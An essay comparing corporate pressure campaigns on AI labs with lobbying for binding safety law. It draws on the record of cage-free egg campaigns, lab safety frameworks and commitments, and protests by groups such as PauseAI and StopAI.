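# Corporate pressure campaigns on AI labs compared with lobbying governments for safety

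## The two strategies and the record of cage-free campaigns

A corporate campaign is organised pressure on a named company, through negotiation, publicity or protest, to make it adopt a stated policy. Lobbyists for regulation ask governments for rules that bind every company in a jurisdiction and carry legal penalties. People worried about the safety of artificial intelligence use both methods to influence AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, campaigns against individual labs. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund have put much of their effort into legislation, notably in California. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the training of more powerful models, both protests outside labs' offices and lobbies politicians.

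A successful corporate campaign ends in a voluntary commitment, which no law obliges the company to make or keep. The company can make it within weeks and drop it just as fast. A law takes longer and may never pass, but it applies even to companies that would have promised nothing, and a court can enforce it.

People who want to use corporate campaigns on AI labs rely heavily on one precedent, the campaigns against caged hens. Most of the world's laying hens live in rows of stacked battery cages, with less than half a square foot per bird. A cage-free pledge is a food company's public promise to buy only eggs from hens not kept in cages, usually by a set date. Companies had made more than 2,750 of these pledges by September 2025, according to *Better for Animals*, an evidence review by Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that advises donors.

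### How a cage-free campaign runs

Campaigners usually start by targeting a food company rather than a farm. Shoppers do not know egg producers' names, and producers rarely convert a barn until a large customer requires it. *Tactics In Practice*, a guide from Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, describes the food company as the point in the supply chain where pressure has the widest effect. The warehouse grocer Costco, the example used in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023), was a good target because it sold a great many eggs under a name that the public knew.

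The ask, the specific change that a campaign demands, comes next. The cage-free campaigns had only one, which was that companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. Anyone can understand this demand, and an auditor can check compliance by looking for cages.

The campaigners then approach the company in private, and many companies settle at this stage. In Mendez and Peacock's records for 2006 to 2018, the average country had 10.5 pledges in a given year but only 1.9 pressure campaigns. After talks with Costco failed in 2015, a coalition of advocacy groups went public with street protests, newspaper advertisements, petitions, shareholder activism and undercover footage from the company's supply chain. If a company still refuses, campaigners sometimes target its suppliers, buyers and other business partners, a tactic known as secondary targeting.

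Costco made its cage-free pledge in December 2015. By September 2018, 89% of the shell eggs it sold in the United States came from cage-free hens, which affected roughly 9.6 million birds a year. Companies watch their rivals during such a campaign. Early in 2015, the caterers Sodexo and Aramark had extended older, partial pledges to all their egg products, with a 2020 deadline. Compass then promised the same for 2019, and within two years most of the large American buyers had followed. Many of the deadlines were negotiated or copied from others, and had little to do with how long it would take to rebuild barns. According to a Humane League count cited by Faunalytics, leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to fulfill their pledges.

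A pledge therefore leads to a second campaign to make the company keep it. Advocacy groups publish report cards that name the companies behind schedule. In *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026), the Humane League, one of the main campaigning groups, covers caterers, packaged-goods brands and restaurants in separate reports, and complains that some companies have deleted their cage-free policies. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, named Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among the brands falling short of decade-old promises. If public criticism fails, campaigners resume their protests. The grocery group Ahold Delhaize postponed its 2025 deadline, faced a new campaign, and recommitted with a 2032 deadline, which counts as a win for the campaigners despite the seven-year delay.

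### How many pledges companies have kept

The fulfilment rate is the share of pledges due by a given date that companies have publicly reported as met. In August 2025 the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal-protection groups, announced a rate of 92% for deadlines up to 2024, up from 89% a year earlier (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The count covered 1,147 companies (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*). Six months later Chicken Watch, a public database of pledges, gave a much lower figure for deadlines up to 2025.

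| Pledge | Deadline | Counted in | Reported as met | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | 2024 or earlier | July 2025 | 92% | Food Processing |
| Cage-free eggs | End of 2025 only | September 2025 | 16% of 1,116 | Animal Charity Evaluators |
| Cage-free eggs | 2025 or earlier | February 2026 | 64% | Faunalytics |
| Better Chicken Commitment | 2025 or earlier | February 2026 | 6% | Faunalytics |

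The share of due cage-free pledges that companies had met fell over six months because the number due roughly doubled, not because companies went back on a quarter of their promises. About 40% of all cage-free pledges fell due in 2025. Among pledges due earlier, the share met had not fallen, and Chicken Watch put it at 93% in February 2026. If the two trackers were counting much the same pledges, the figures imply that companies had by then met about a third of those due in 2025.

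Timing explains part of the gap. The February count came about a month after the 2025 deadline, whereas every company in the 92% figure had at least six months after its deadline, and some had several years. Companies that report no progress also count as failures, though some may have been buying cage-free eggs without announcing it. In September 2025, companies were reporting no progress on 643 of the 1,116 pledges due that December. Even so, the 92% figure covers companies that had set earlier deadlines, and it was a poor predictor of how the rest would behave.

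A rate of this kind also gives a small café chain the same weight as Walmart, so the share of hens kept cage-free should be measured separately. In the United States that share rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%, a large change for a decade of farming. Faunalytics quotes an estimate that meeting every American pledge due by 2025 would require 75%. Companies that missed their deadlines blame short supply and high prices. But in a survey of 37 American egg producers, none expected a lasting shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026; 49% expected ample supply and 46% only brief gaps. Producers build barns to fill the orders they have, so buyers who delay ordering are partly responsible for the short supply they blame.

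The Better Chicken Commitment, which dates from 2016 and covers chickens raised for meat, has fared far worse. Companies that sign it agree to more space per bird, enriched housing, humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds, and checks by an outside auditor. By February 2026, companies had met only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and only 1% in North America. Of the companies with pledges due by 2025, 76% had reported nothing.

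The cost estimates that Faunalytics collects overlap for the two pledges, so cost, the usual explanation, does not clearly distinguish them. Meeting the chicken standard adds 6% to 22% to the cost of production, and cage-free housing adds at least 8% to 19%. The pledges differ more in what they ask companies to do. Removing cages is one visible change, and producers can recover its cost through the higher price of cage-free eggs. The chicken standard asks for several changes at once, and companies have resisted the slower-growing breeds most of all because these birds need more feed, land and water. British firms have made progress on space and living conditions but have resisted switching breeds.

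### Pledges and laws

Egg farmers faced pressure from state laws as well as corporate pledges. California voters approved a confinement law in 2008, but its wording was vague enough for some producers to move hens into "enriched" cages, which are larger and have perches and nests. Starting in 2015, a second law applied the same standard to every egg sold in the state, wherever the hen lived. Massachusetts voters approved a stricter sales ban in 2016 with 77% of the vote, California tightened its own rules in 2018, and Washington, Oregon and Michigan passed cage-free laws in 2019. By early 2026, ten states had banned battery cages, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both.

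That number may already be too high, because opponents can overturn a law even though it is harder to abandon than a pledge. In November 2026 a judge struck down Arizona's rule and rejected the state agriculture department's claim to broad regulatory authority (Fischer, 2026, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*). The federal government has challenged other states' laws in court. A judge dismissed its suit against Michigan in October 2026 because the government lacked standing, the right to bring the case, which left open whether the state law conflicts with federal egg rules (Arney, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*). In California another federal judge let a similar suit proceed, though Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* notes that the state may appeal on the same point.

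The European Union's 1999 hen-welfare directive effectively banned battery cages from 2012. It still permits enriched cages, so European campaigners continued to collect company pledges. The directive also does not cover imported eggs. Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026) estimates that about nine in ten imported eggs and egg products come from caged hens. The value of egg imports rose from around €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025. The European Commission is due to propose new rules for laying hens, including import requirements, by the end of 2026.

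The two strategies also reinforce each other. Several leaders of the animal movement told Animal Charity Evaluators that corporate campaigns had prepared the ground for legislation, and cited the American state laws. Faunalytics expects laws to bring in the stragglers that pledges miss. This makes it hard to tell which strategy got hens out of cages, especially in the United States, where three things happened at almost the same time. California's sales rule took effect in 2015, most of the big pledges date from 2015 to 2017, and an outbreak of bird flu that began in December 2014 killed 12% of the laying flock. The outbreak raised the price of ordinary eggs, narrowed the premium on cage-free ones, and forced farmers to restock just as they were deciding what kind of barn to build.

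### The 44-country study

Mendez and Peacock tried to pull these causes apart by looking beyond the United States. They followed 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 and recorded four things for each year: the share of hens in cage-free housing, the running total of pledges that applied there, whether a ban on some or all cages was in force, and how many birds had died because of avian influenza. Their basic model is

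cage-free share = constant + b₁ × pledges + b₂ × law + b₃ × flu deaths + year effect + country effect + error

The year effect accounts for anything that affected all the countries at once. The country effect represents lasting differences between countries, such as Swiss shoppers caring more about hens than shoppers elsewhere. To handle these differences, the model includes each country's average for every variable, a method called correlated random effects. The coefficient b₁ then measures how far a country's cage-free share moves when it gains a pledge, compared with the same country at other times. The model is non-linear because a share cannot fall below zero or exceed 100%.

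Each additional pledge is associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share of a country's flock, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. Canada gained 16 pledges in 2017, which by this estimate would move 0.56% of its flock, or nearly 147,000 hens, out of cages. By 2022 nearly 500 companies with American operations had made pledges. At 0.035 points each, they would account for about 17 points of a 40-point rise. This calculation is rough because the coefficient is an average across countries and a pledge from McDonald's affects far more eggs than most pledges do.

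Causation might also run backwards, since companies may promise more readily where farmers are already leaving cages. To test for this, Mendez and Peacock used pressure campaigns as an instrument, a variable that should affect how farmers house hens only through pledges, since campaigners almost never target egg producers. They found no sign of this reverse effect, but the test depends on that assumption. If growing public opposition to cages in a country attracts campaigners, makes companies more willing to pledge and persuades farmers to change at the same time, a model that removes only lasting differences between countries will overestimate the effect of pledges.

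The choice of model matters even more. In the study's two linear models, each pledge adds 0.014 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while a law adds a statistically significant 5.2 points. In the preferred model, which is curved, a law adds 0.04 points, but the confidence interval runs from about −5.7 to +5.8, wide enough to include the linear result. There are decent statistical reasons to prefer the curved model, but the two kinds of model give opposite answers on whether pledges or laws did more for hens. The data on law are thin in any case, because most EU countries brought in their ban in the same year and the study treats a ban on battery cages and a ban on all cages as the same thing.

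The study also had no data on price premiums, an omission that may inflate the estimated effect of pledges, or on companies' market shares, an omission that may shrink it. Its data end in 2018, before most deadlines arrived. Both authors worked for the research arm of The Humane League when they planned the study, and that arm initially funded it, although they registered their analysis in advance and published most of the data. They have moderate confidence in the result, which seems about right, because the pledges probably moved some hens out of cages but the number remains uncertain.

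In the cost estimate that advocates cite most, Saulius Šimčikas calculated in 2019 that each dollar spent on winning pledges improved between 9 and 120 years of chicken life, including both laying hens and meat chickens. Even the low end is cheap, but Šimčikas based the figures on past campaigns and warned that they might not hold for later ones, when the easiest companies have already signed. Animal Charity Evaluators expects such campaigns to work best on consumer brands that compete on reputation. It expects them to do worse where a few producers control most of the supply, where the state regards the product as strategically important, or where outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had kept its promises.

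## Whether the method can work on labs in a race

AI labs look like poor targets by Animal Charity Evaluators' standards because they are few, strategically important to governments and hard for outsiders to check. The labs are also in a race, so each expects to lose money, staff or influence if it slows down alone, whereas a restaurant chain that pays more for eggs faces no comparable risk.

### The case for copying the campaigns

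Some AI safety advocates have argued since 2023 that the method could still work on AI labs. They note that similar pressure has worked outside farming. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of lethal-injection drugs, and activists probably hastened Starbucks's adoption of fair-trade coffee. These advocates also noted that AI safety had research institutes that advised on policy and small protest groups that demanded a halt to training, but no professional campaigning group like the Humane League.

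Holden Karnofsky made a similar case in a July 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded cage-free campaigns, which he regards as probably its most successful programme. Any proposed law drew in many interest groups that fought over every line, whereas a food company might sign a pledge after ten protesters turned up. This worked only because companies had cheap ways to help hens. Karnofsky believes that labs have many equally cheap measures available, such as filters that block dangerous requests and controls against secret tampering with a model, and that advocates neglect these while they hold out for a law.

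Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, as he told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He agrees with Wiblin that getting the risk from AI down to a low level requires government policy. But he claims that pressure on companies will achieve more for the effort, even if it cannot reduce the risk that far on its own.

He does not expect a campaign against labs to copy the egg campaigns exactly. Labs are bigger than food companies and probably more willing to ignore a protest, so he would rely more on the competition for staff. Bad publicity changes how employees feel about their employer, and a lab with a better reputation can then hire staff away from its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices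 attracted them, and that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job.

Wiblin raised xAI as a counterexample. In 2025 its chatbot Grok began calling itself Hitler, the press covered the story widely, and the company kept hiring. Karnofsky replied that some food companies also have worse standards than others, and that the world is still safer if only the leading companies improve than if none do.

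### When a company gives in

A simple rule from animal campaigning predicts that a company will concede when

expected cost of the campaign ≥ expected cost of the ask

The harm a campaign does to a company includes lost sales, wasted management time, staff who leave, and candidates who turn down job offers. Executives can only guess at much of this harm, and they also act on conscience, so the rule is a rough guide drawn from experience. The figures in this table are invented.

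| Company | Ask | Cost of the ask | Expected cost of the campaign | Concedes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant chain | Cage-free eggs for a year | $3 million | $4 million | Yes |
| AI lab | One published safety test | $5 million | $50 million | Yes |
| AI lab | A three-month delay | $2 billion | $50 million | No |

Switching to cage-free eggs adds 15%, or $3 million a year, to the restaurant chain's $20 million egg bill. The lab faces a one-in-four chance that the campaign will cost it $200 million in customers and recruits, an expected loss of $50 million. That is far more than the $5 million cost of the safety test, but far less than the $2 billion in business that the lab would lose during a three-month delay. The restaurant chain can also be sure that its egg bill will not rise much further, while a lab that expects the winner of the race to control an enormously valuable technology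 may see no limit to what it could lose by falling behind.

The race also gives campaigners some leverage, because it makes disruption more expensive. If a 13-week delay costs $2 billion, each lost week costs about $154 million, so a staff revolt that stopped work for one week would cost the lab about thirty times as much as the safety test. That would still not be enough to win the delay. If every lost week costs the same, campaigners who want a 13-week delay must threaten about 13 weeks of disruption. A fiercer race doesn't change this, because it raises the cost of the delay and the cost of the disruption equally. This kind of pressure therefore suits demands with a modest, fixed cost.

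### The case for binding rules

Most of the $2 billion in the example goes to rivals that keep working. If a law made every lab wait three months, each would keep its place in the race and lose much less. Wiblin put this argument to Karnofsky in the 80,000 Hours interview. The argument depends on safety being expensive and on a lab losing ground if it acts alone. Supporters of binding rules often add that one careless lab can undo the good done by all the others.

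How much labs must give up depends on how safe people want AI to be. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, including careful training, strong safeguards and a slower pace. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that reducing risk that far would take many years of slowdown. Campaigners could win a good part of what is needed one company at a time if Amodei is right. But if Lifland is right, their most important demand is a delay that no lab would accept on its own. Even Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast labs use AI to improve AI, and he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards it.

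In November 2026 Anthropic, acting on its own, postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

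Anthropic therefore accepted some competitive disadvantage without a law requiring it. But the AI Futures Project estimates, using its model, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research while it waited. The estimate leaves out the benefits of better security, and Anthropic's commercial loss may be larger than a few days' worth. Even so, Anthropic's acceptance of a delay that barely slows research is weak evidence that a lab would accept one that slows it a lot. Amodei also describes the decision as Anthropic's own, so it does not show that outsiders could force a less willing lab to do the same.

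A less dramatic promise may cause a longer delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule in force while AI took over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on Lifland's figures would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

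Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that campaigners should not judge a demand by its length, since a two-week wait before each new model is used could achieve more than a single six-week pause in training.

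### What one careless lab can undo

The comparison with cage-free campaigns is weakest when some companies refuse to take part. A company's cage-free pledge helps the hens it covers even if every other company refuses to make one, and even if the company breaks it after a few months. But a lab that drops its precautions for a few months could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone, including the customers of more careful labs.

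Suppose that five labs each carry an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If campaigners persuade three of the labs to halve their risk, the total becomes

1 − (0.99³ × 0.98²) ≈ 6.8%

Partial success has removed more than a quarter of the risk. Now suppose the most reckless lab is in the lead and its conduct alone decides the outcome. The campaign then leaves the risk at 2%, because the three labs that improved have no influence on the result.

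The truth may lie between these two models. Perhaps only the leader's conduct matters, but any of the five labs could become the leader. If their chances are equal, the campaign reduces the risk from 2% to 1.4%. If the new precautions slow the three careful labs so much that their combined chance of leading drops from 60% to 30%, the risk is 1.7%, and half the benefit is lost. Campaigners therefore have to consider whether a demand will make a careful lab less likely to lead.

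Wiblin feared something close to the reckless-leader model, and added that terrorists could look for the AI with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky answered that the side with most of the resources usually wins. If the most successful labs take precautions, their systems will run much of the economy and can help detect and stop dangerous ones, much as the police usually contain criminals even though they must obey more rules. He accepted that biological weapons might be an exception, and that there would be a problem if the careless labs were level with the others or ahead.

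All three calculations also assume that modest precautions reduce the risk at all. Some pessimists, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think safety work achieves almost nothing until it passes a high threshold. Karnofsky disagrees because he thinks an AI with flawed goals might not want to take over the world and could still do useful safety research.

A national law does not fully solve the problem of the careless lab either, because it does not bind foreign companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement. An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless suggests starting with domestic rules. Slower progress in America would also slow Chinese companies, which would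 have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

Lifland sees serious problems with letting a government block dangerous models, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. Mowshowitz considers the threat of lawsuits vital but an inadequate substitute for regulation, because a lab's incentives do not match the public interest.

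### Slowing down together

Labs might also escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but Karnofsky doubts that enough of them want to. He thinks too many of the people involved either do not believe in the risks or are willing to take them, so he rejects the common view that the race is a coordination problem, in which everyone would prefer to go slower if the others did too. If Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

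Events since that interview partly contradict Karnofsky. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Supporting a slowdown in public is much easier than carrying one out, so Karnofsky may still be right about how these companies would behave. If he is, the case for binding law is stronger, because labs that want to race will not stop when their rivals promise to.

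Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying customers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make a subscription worth less. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law.

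*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to joint restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The suit may well fail, since a court would have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. But it shows a legal difficulty that the egg campaigns did not face. Campaigners can still ask each lab separately for the same safety test. If they ask a lab to slow down only if its rivals do too, which would protect it from losing ground, they come closer to the conduct that the plaintiffs call illegal.

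### Vague asks and the appearance of safety

Tyler Johnston, who has campaigned for cage-free eggs, warns in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that a company that gives in to a campaign wants to end it with as little effort as possible, and that looking safer may be easier than being safer. His example is a campaign against labs' safety frameworks, the published policies on how they test models for severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The campaigners ran advertisements quoting lab leaders' warnings of catastrophe. Johnston considers both the warnings and the frameworks useful, if inadequate. If campaigners punish labs for them, he argues, leaders will say less and labs will publish less, while companies that never mentioned the danger will escape criticism.

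One critic replied that the public should know when people believe their product could cause a catastrophe and build it anyway. Another argued that radical groups make moderate ones look more reasonable. Johnston agreed that radical demands can have this effect, but he did not accept that attacking a modest reform helps to win it. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam only spread the myth that the change was meaningless, and the second critic withdrew the objection. He prefers the example of Mercy for Animals, an advocacy group that publicly praised the fast-food chain Popeyes for a promise on chicken welfare. The praise showed other restaurants that they would earn credit for moving ahead of competitors and face protests if they fell behind.

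Praise and protest both require a demand that someone can check. An auditor can check a farm for cages, but a promise to "accept outside audits" leaves open who carries them out, which models they cover and what counts as failure. Companies tend to prefer promises they cannot clearly break. When Johnston graded the safety frameworks that sixteen companies had promised to publish, he found they differed mostly in how vague they were.

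Campaigners for meat chickens faced a similar problem when they did not yet know which slower-growing breeds were best. They asked companies to promise to use whatever breeds a named certifier approved after completing its research. Labs could likewise promise to run the tests that an independent body approves and to publish the results. Some asks have already become more precise. For example, Amodei wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees so that they can judge its safety practices. Campaigners can at least check whether a lab has granted that access.

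## What pressure on AI labs has achieved

### The Midas Project's first campaign

Tyler Johnston, who had worked for The Humane League, launched The Midas Project in June 2024 to pressure AI companies as that group had pressured egg buyers. In the launch post, Johnston described the risks from AI as partly a market failure, because companies in an arms race cut corners and consumers who would prefer more caution can't easily show it through what they buy. Johnston thought regulation, the usual remedy for a market failure, was the most promising one for AI, but that governments were moving too slowly and nobody knew which safeguards would prove most useful. In the meantime, Johnston argued, campaigners could shame the least careful companies into matching the industry's better ones.

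The first target was Cognition, a startup valued at $2 billion that makes Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs code on its own. Johnston could find no published safety policy from Cognition, and the company did not answer his emails. He asked it to publish a policy on testing its product for serious risks, as most leading labs had done. Johnston chose a small company because he expected larger ones to be harder to win against. Animal campaigners had also started small, getting foie gras off the menus of local restaurants years before they took on McDonald's.

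One critic replied that Cognition was the wrong kind of company to target because it appeared to build on other firms' models instead of training large ones itself. The critic thought much of the danger comes from labs that use their own models to speed up AI research, and that companies like Cognition would probably be bought or fade away. Johnston broadly agreed that the big labs mattered more, but defended targeting Cognition as a way to gain supporters and a reputation.

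Another critic doubted that publicity could hurt a company whose customers are other businesses, and suggested targeting employees, investors and regulators. Johnston answered that animal groups had been most successful with caterers, which also sell to institutions. A caterer loses a contract worth millions when a hospital or university switches to a competitor. The critic conceded the point, and Johnston welcomed the advice about employees.

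Cognition responded with an acceptable use policy, a set of rules for customers, which is much less than the risk testing Johnston had asked for. No larger concession is on record. In a later fundraising appeal, The Midas Project admitted to a "weak track record" on changing how companies govern themselves. The group had run on less than $25,000 and one full-time employee, and some institutional funders found its work too adversarial to support. Johnston suspects that companies ignore such campaigns until they reach a critical mass. If a company concedes only when a campaign would harm it more than meeting the demand would, Cognition had little reason to concede. The result is therefore poor evidence about what a campaign with The Humane League's budget could do.

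### Promises made to governments

The Midas Project had stronger grounds for pressure when companies had already made a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Even some people who welcomed the news had reservations. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from the time, says that almost nobody read the existing frameworks or checked whether labs followed them.

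When the deadline arrived, Johnston's group, The Midas Project (2025), published its Seoul Tracker, which graded all sixteen companies. Ten of them, including Meta, xAI and the French lab Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published frameworks, but some of them had started work on theirs before the summit. The rest are more likely to have published because of a dated promise to two governments than because they feared a bad grade from a small watchdog.

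*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an older set of promises in much more detail. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen companies, covering matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Apple signed up in 2024. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

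The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did best on promises that already served their interests. For example, all sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public safety information with the government.

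These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. The scoring was also generous in places, since companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. A bigger problem with crediting the White House is that Wang and colleagues could not tell what companies would have done without the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better.

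Some labs have since withdrawn the most demanding promises in their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It made the change in the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that if a careful lab stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and publishes regular risk reports.

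Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The institute is hardly neutral, since it has long campaigned for drastic action on AI, and most of the reviewers Axios names share its concerns. But the labs' own policies show the retreat from pausing, which also fits their economic incentives to keep racing.

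The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, believes the index is influencing discussions inside the companies. He points out that five of the nine answered its latest survey, up from almost none at first. Answering a survey is a modest concession. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh under the same public scrutiny.

### PauseAI and Google DeepMind

Protesters have come closest to a documented success in pressing Google to keep a promise it made at Seoul to be open about its testing, including any role governments played. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a safety report. Journalists noticed before protesters did. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the gap on 9 April, and about a week later Google published a six-page model card, a document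 that describes how a company built and tested a model.

PauseAI gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. Although the group wants a moratorium on frontier AI, its demands that day were much narrower. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the organisers asked the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label the company puts on the release;
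- set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

A protest that PauseAI called its biggest yet drew only a few dozen people. Volunteers then wrote to their members of parliament, and on 29 August PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by sixty British lawmakers, accused Google of a breach of trust. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time. The signatories included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

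Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Google also answered a question it had previously refused to answer. According to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a summary of TIME magazine's coverage, Google named three private testers and said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, only after release. This supported the campaigners' complaint that the government had not tested the model before the public got it.

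The lawmakers and TIME deserve most of the credit for that disclosure, since Google had stonewalled earlier press inquiries, and PauseAI deserves some for recruiting the lawmakers. The case for crediting PauseAI with the safety reports is weak, because the model card came out ten weeks before the protest and Google had already said in May that a longer report would follow. That report came out in late June. For one model, Google's reply met part of the demand about outside testers, but it gave no general definition of deployment and no timetable for future reports.

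### Blockades, hunger strikes and occupations

StopAI wants companies to stop developing human-level and superhuman AI altogether. Its founders belonged to PauseAI until they began to push for breaking the law. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she threw them out. According to a court notice from StopAI, its members blocked a road outside OpenAI in September 2024 and the entrance to an OpenAI office in September and October. On 22 February 2025 they chained and padlocked the front door of another OpenAI office.

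| Date | Action | Size | Demand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | PauseAI protest at Google DeepMind | A few dozen | Keep promises on safety reports | No new policy |
| August 2025 | Lawmakers' letter to Google DeepMind | 60 signatories | The same | Names of testers for one model |
| February 2025 | StopAI blockade of OpenAI | A small group | End development of human-level AI | OpenAI called the police |
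| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 3 strikers | Stop the race | No public reply from Anthropic in the first two weeks |
| August 2026 | Occupation of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office | More than 30 | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | 13 arrests |

The blockades did more harm to the protesters than to OpenAI. Police offered to let the February protesters continue on the pavement a few feet away, and cut the chain when the protesters refused. A jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she later went to jail. But the trial brought StopAI some publicity. About twenty members held a press conference at City Hall before Kaufmyn appeared in court, according to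 Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

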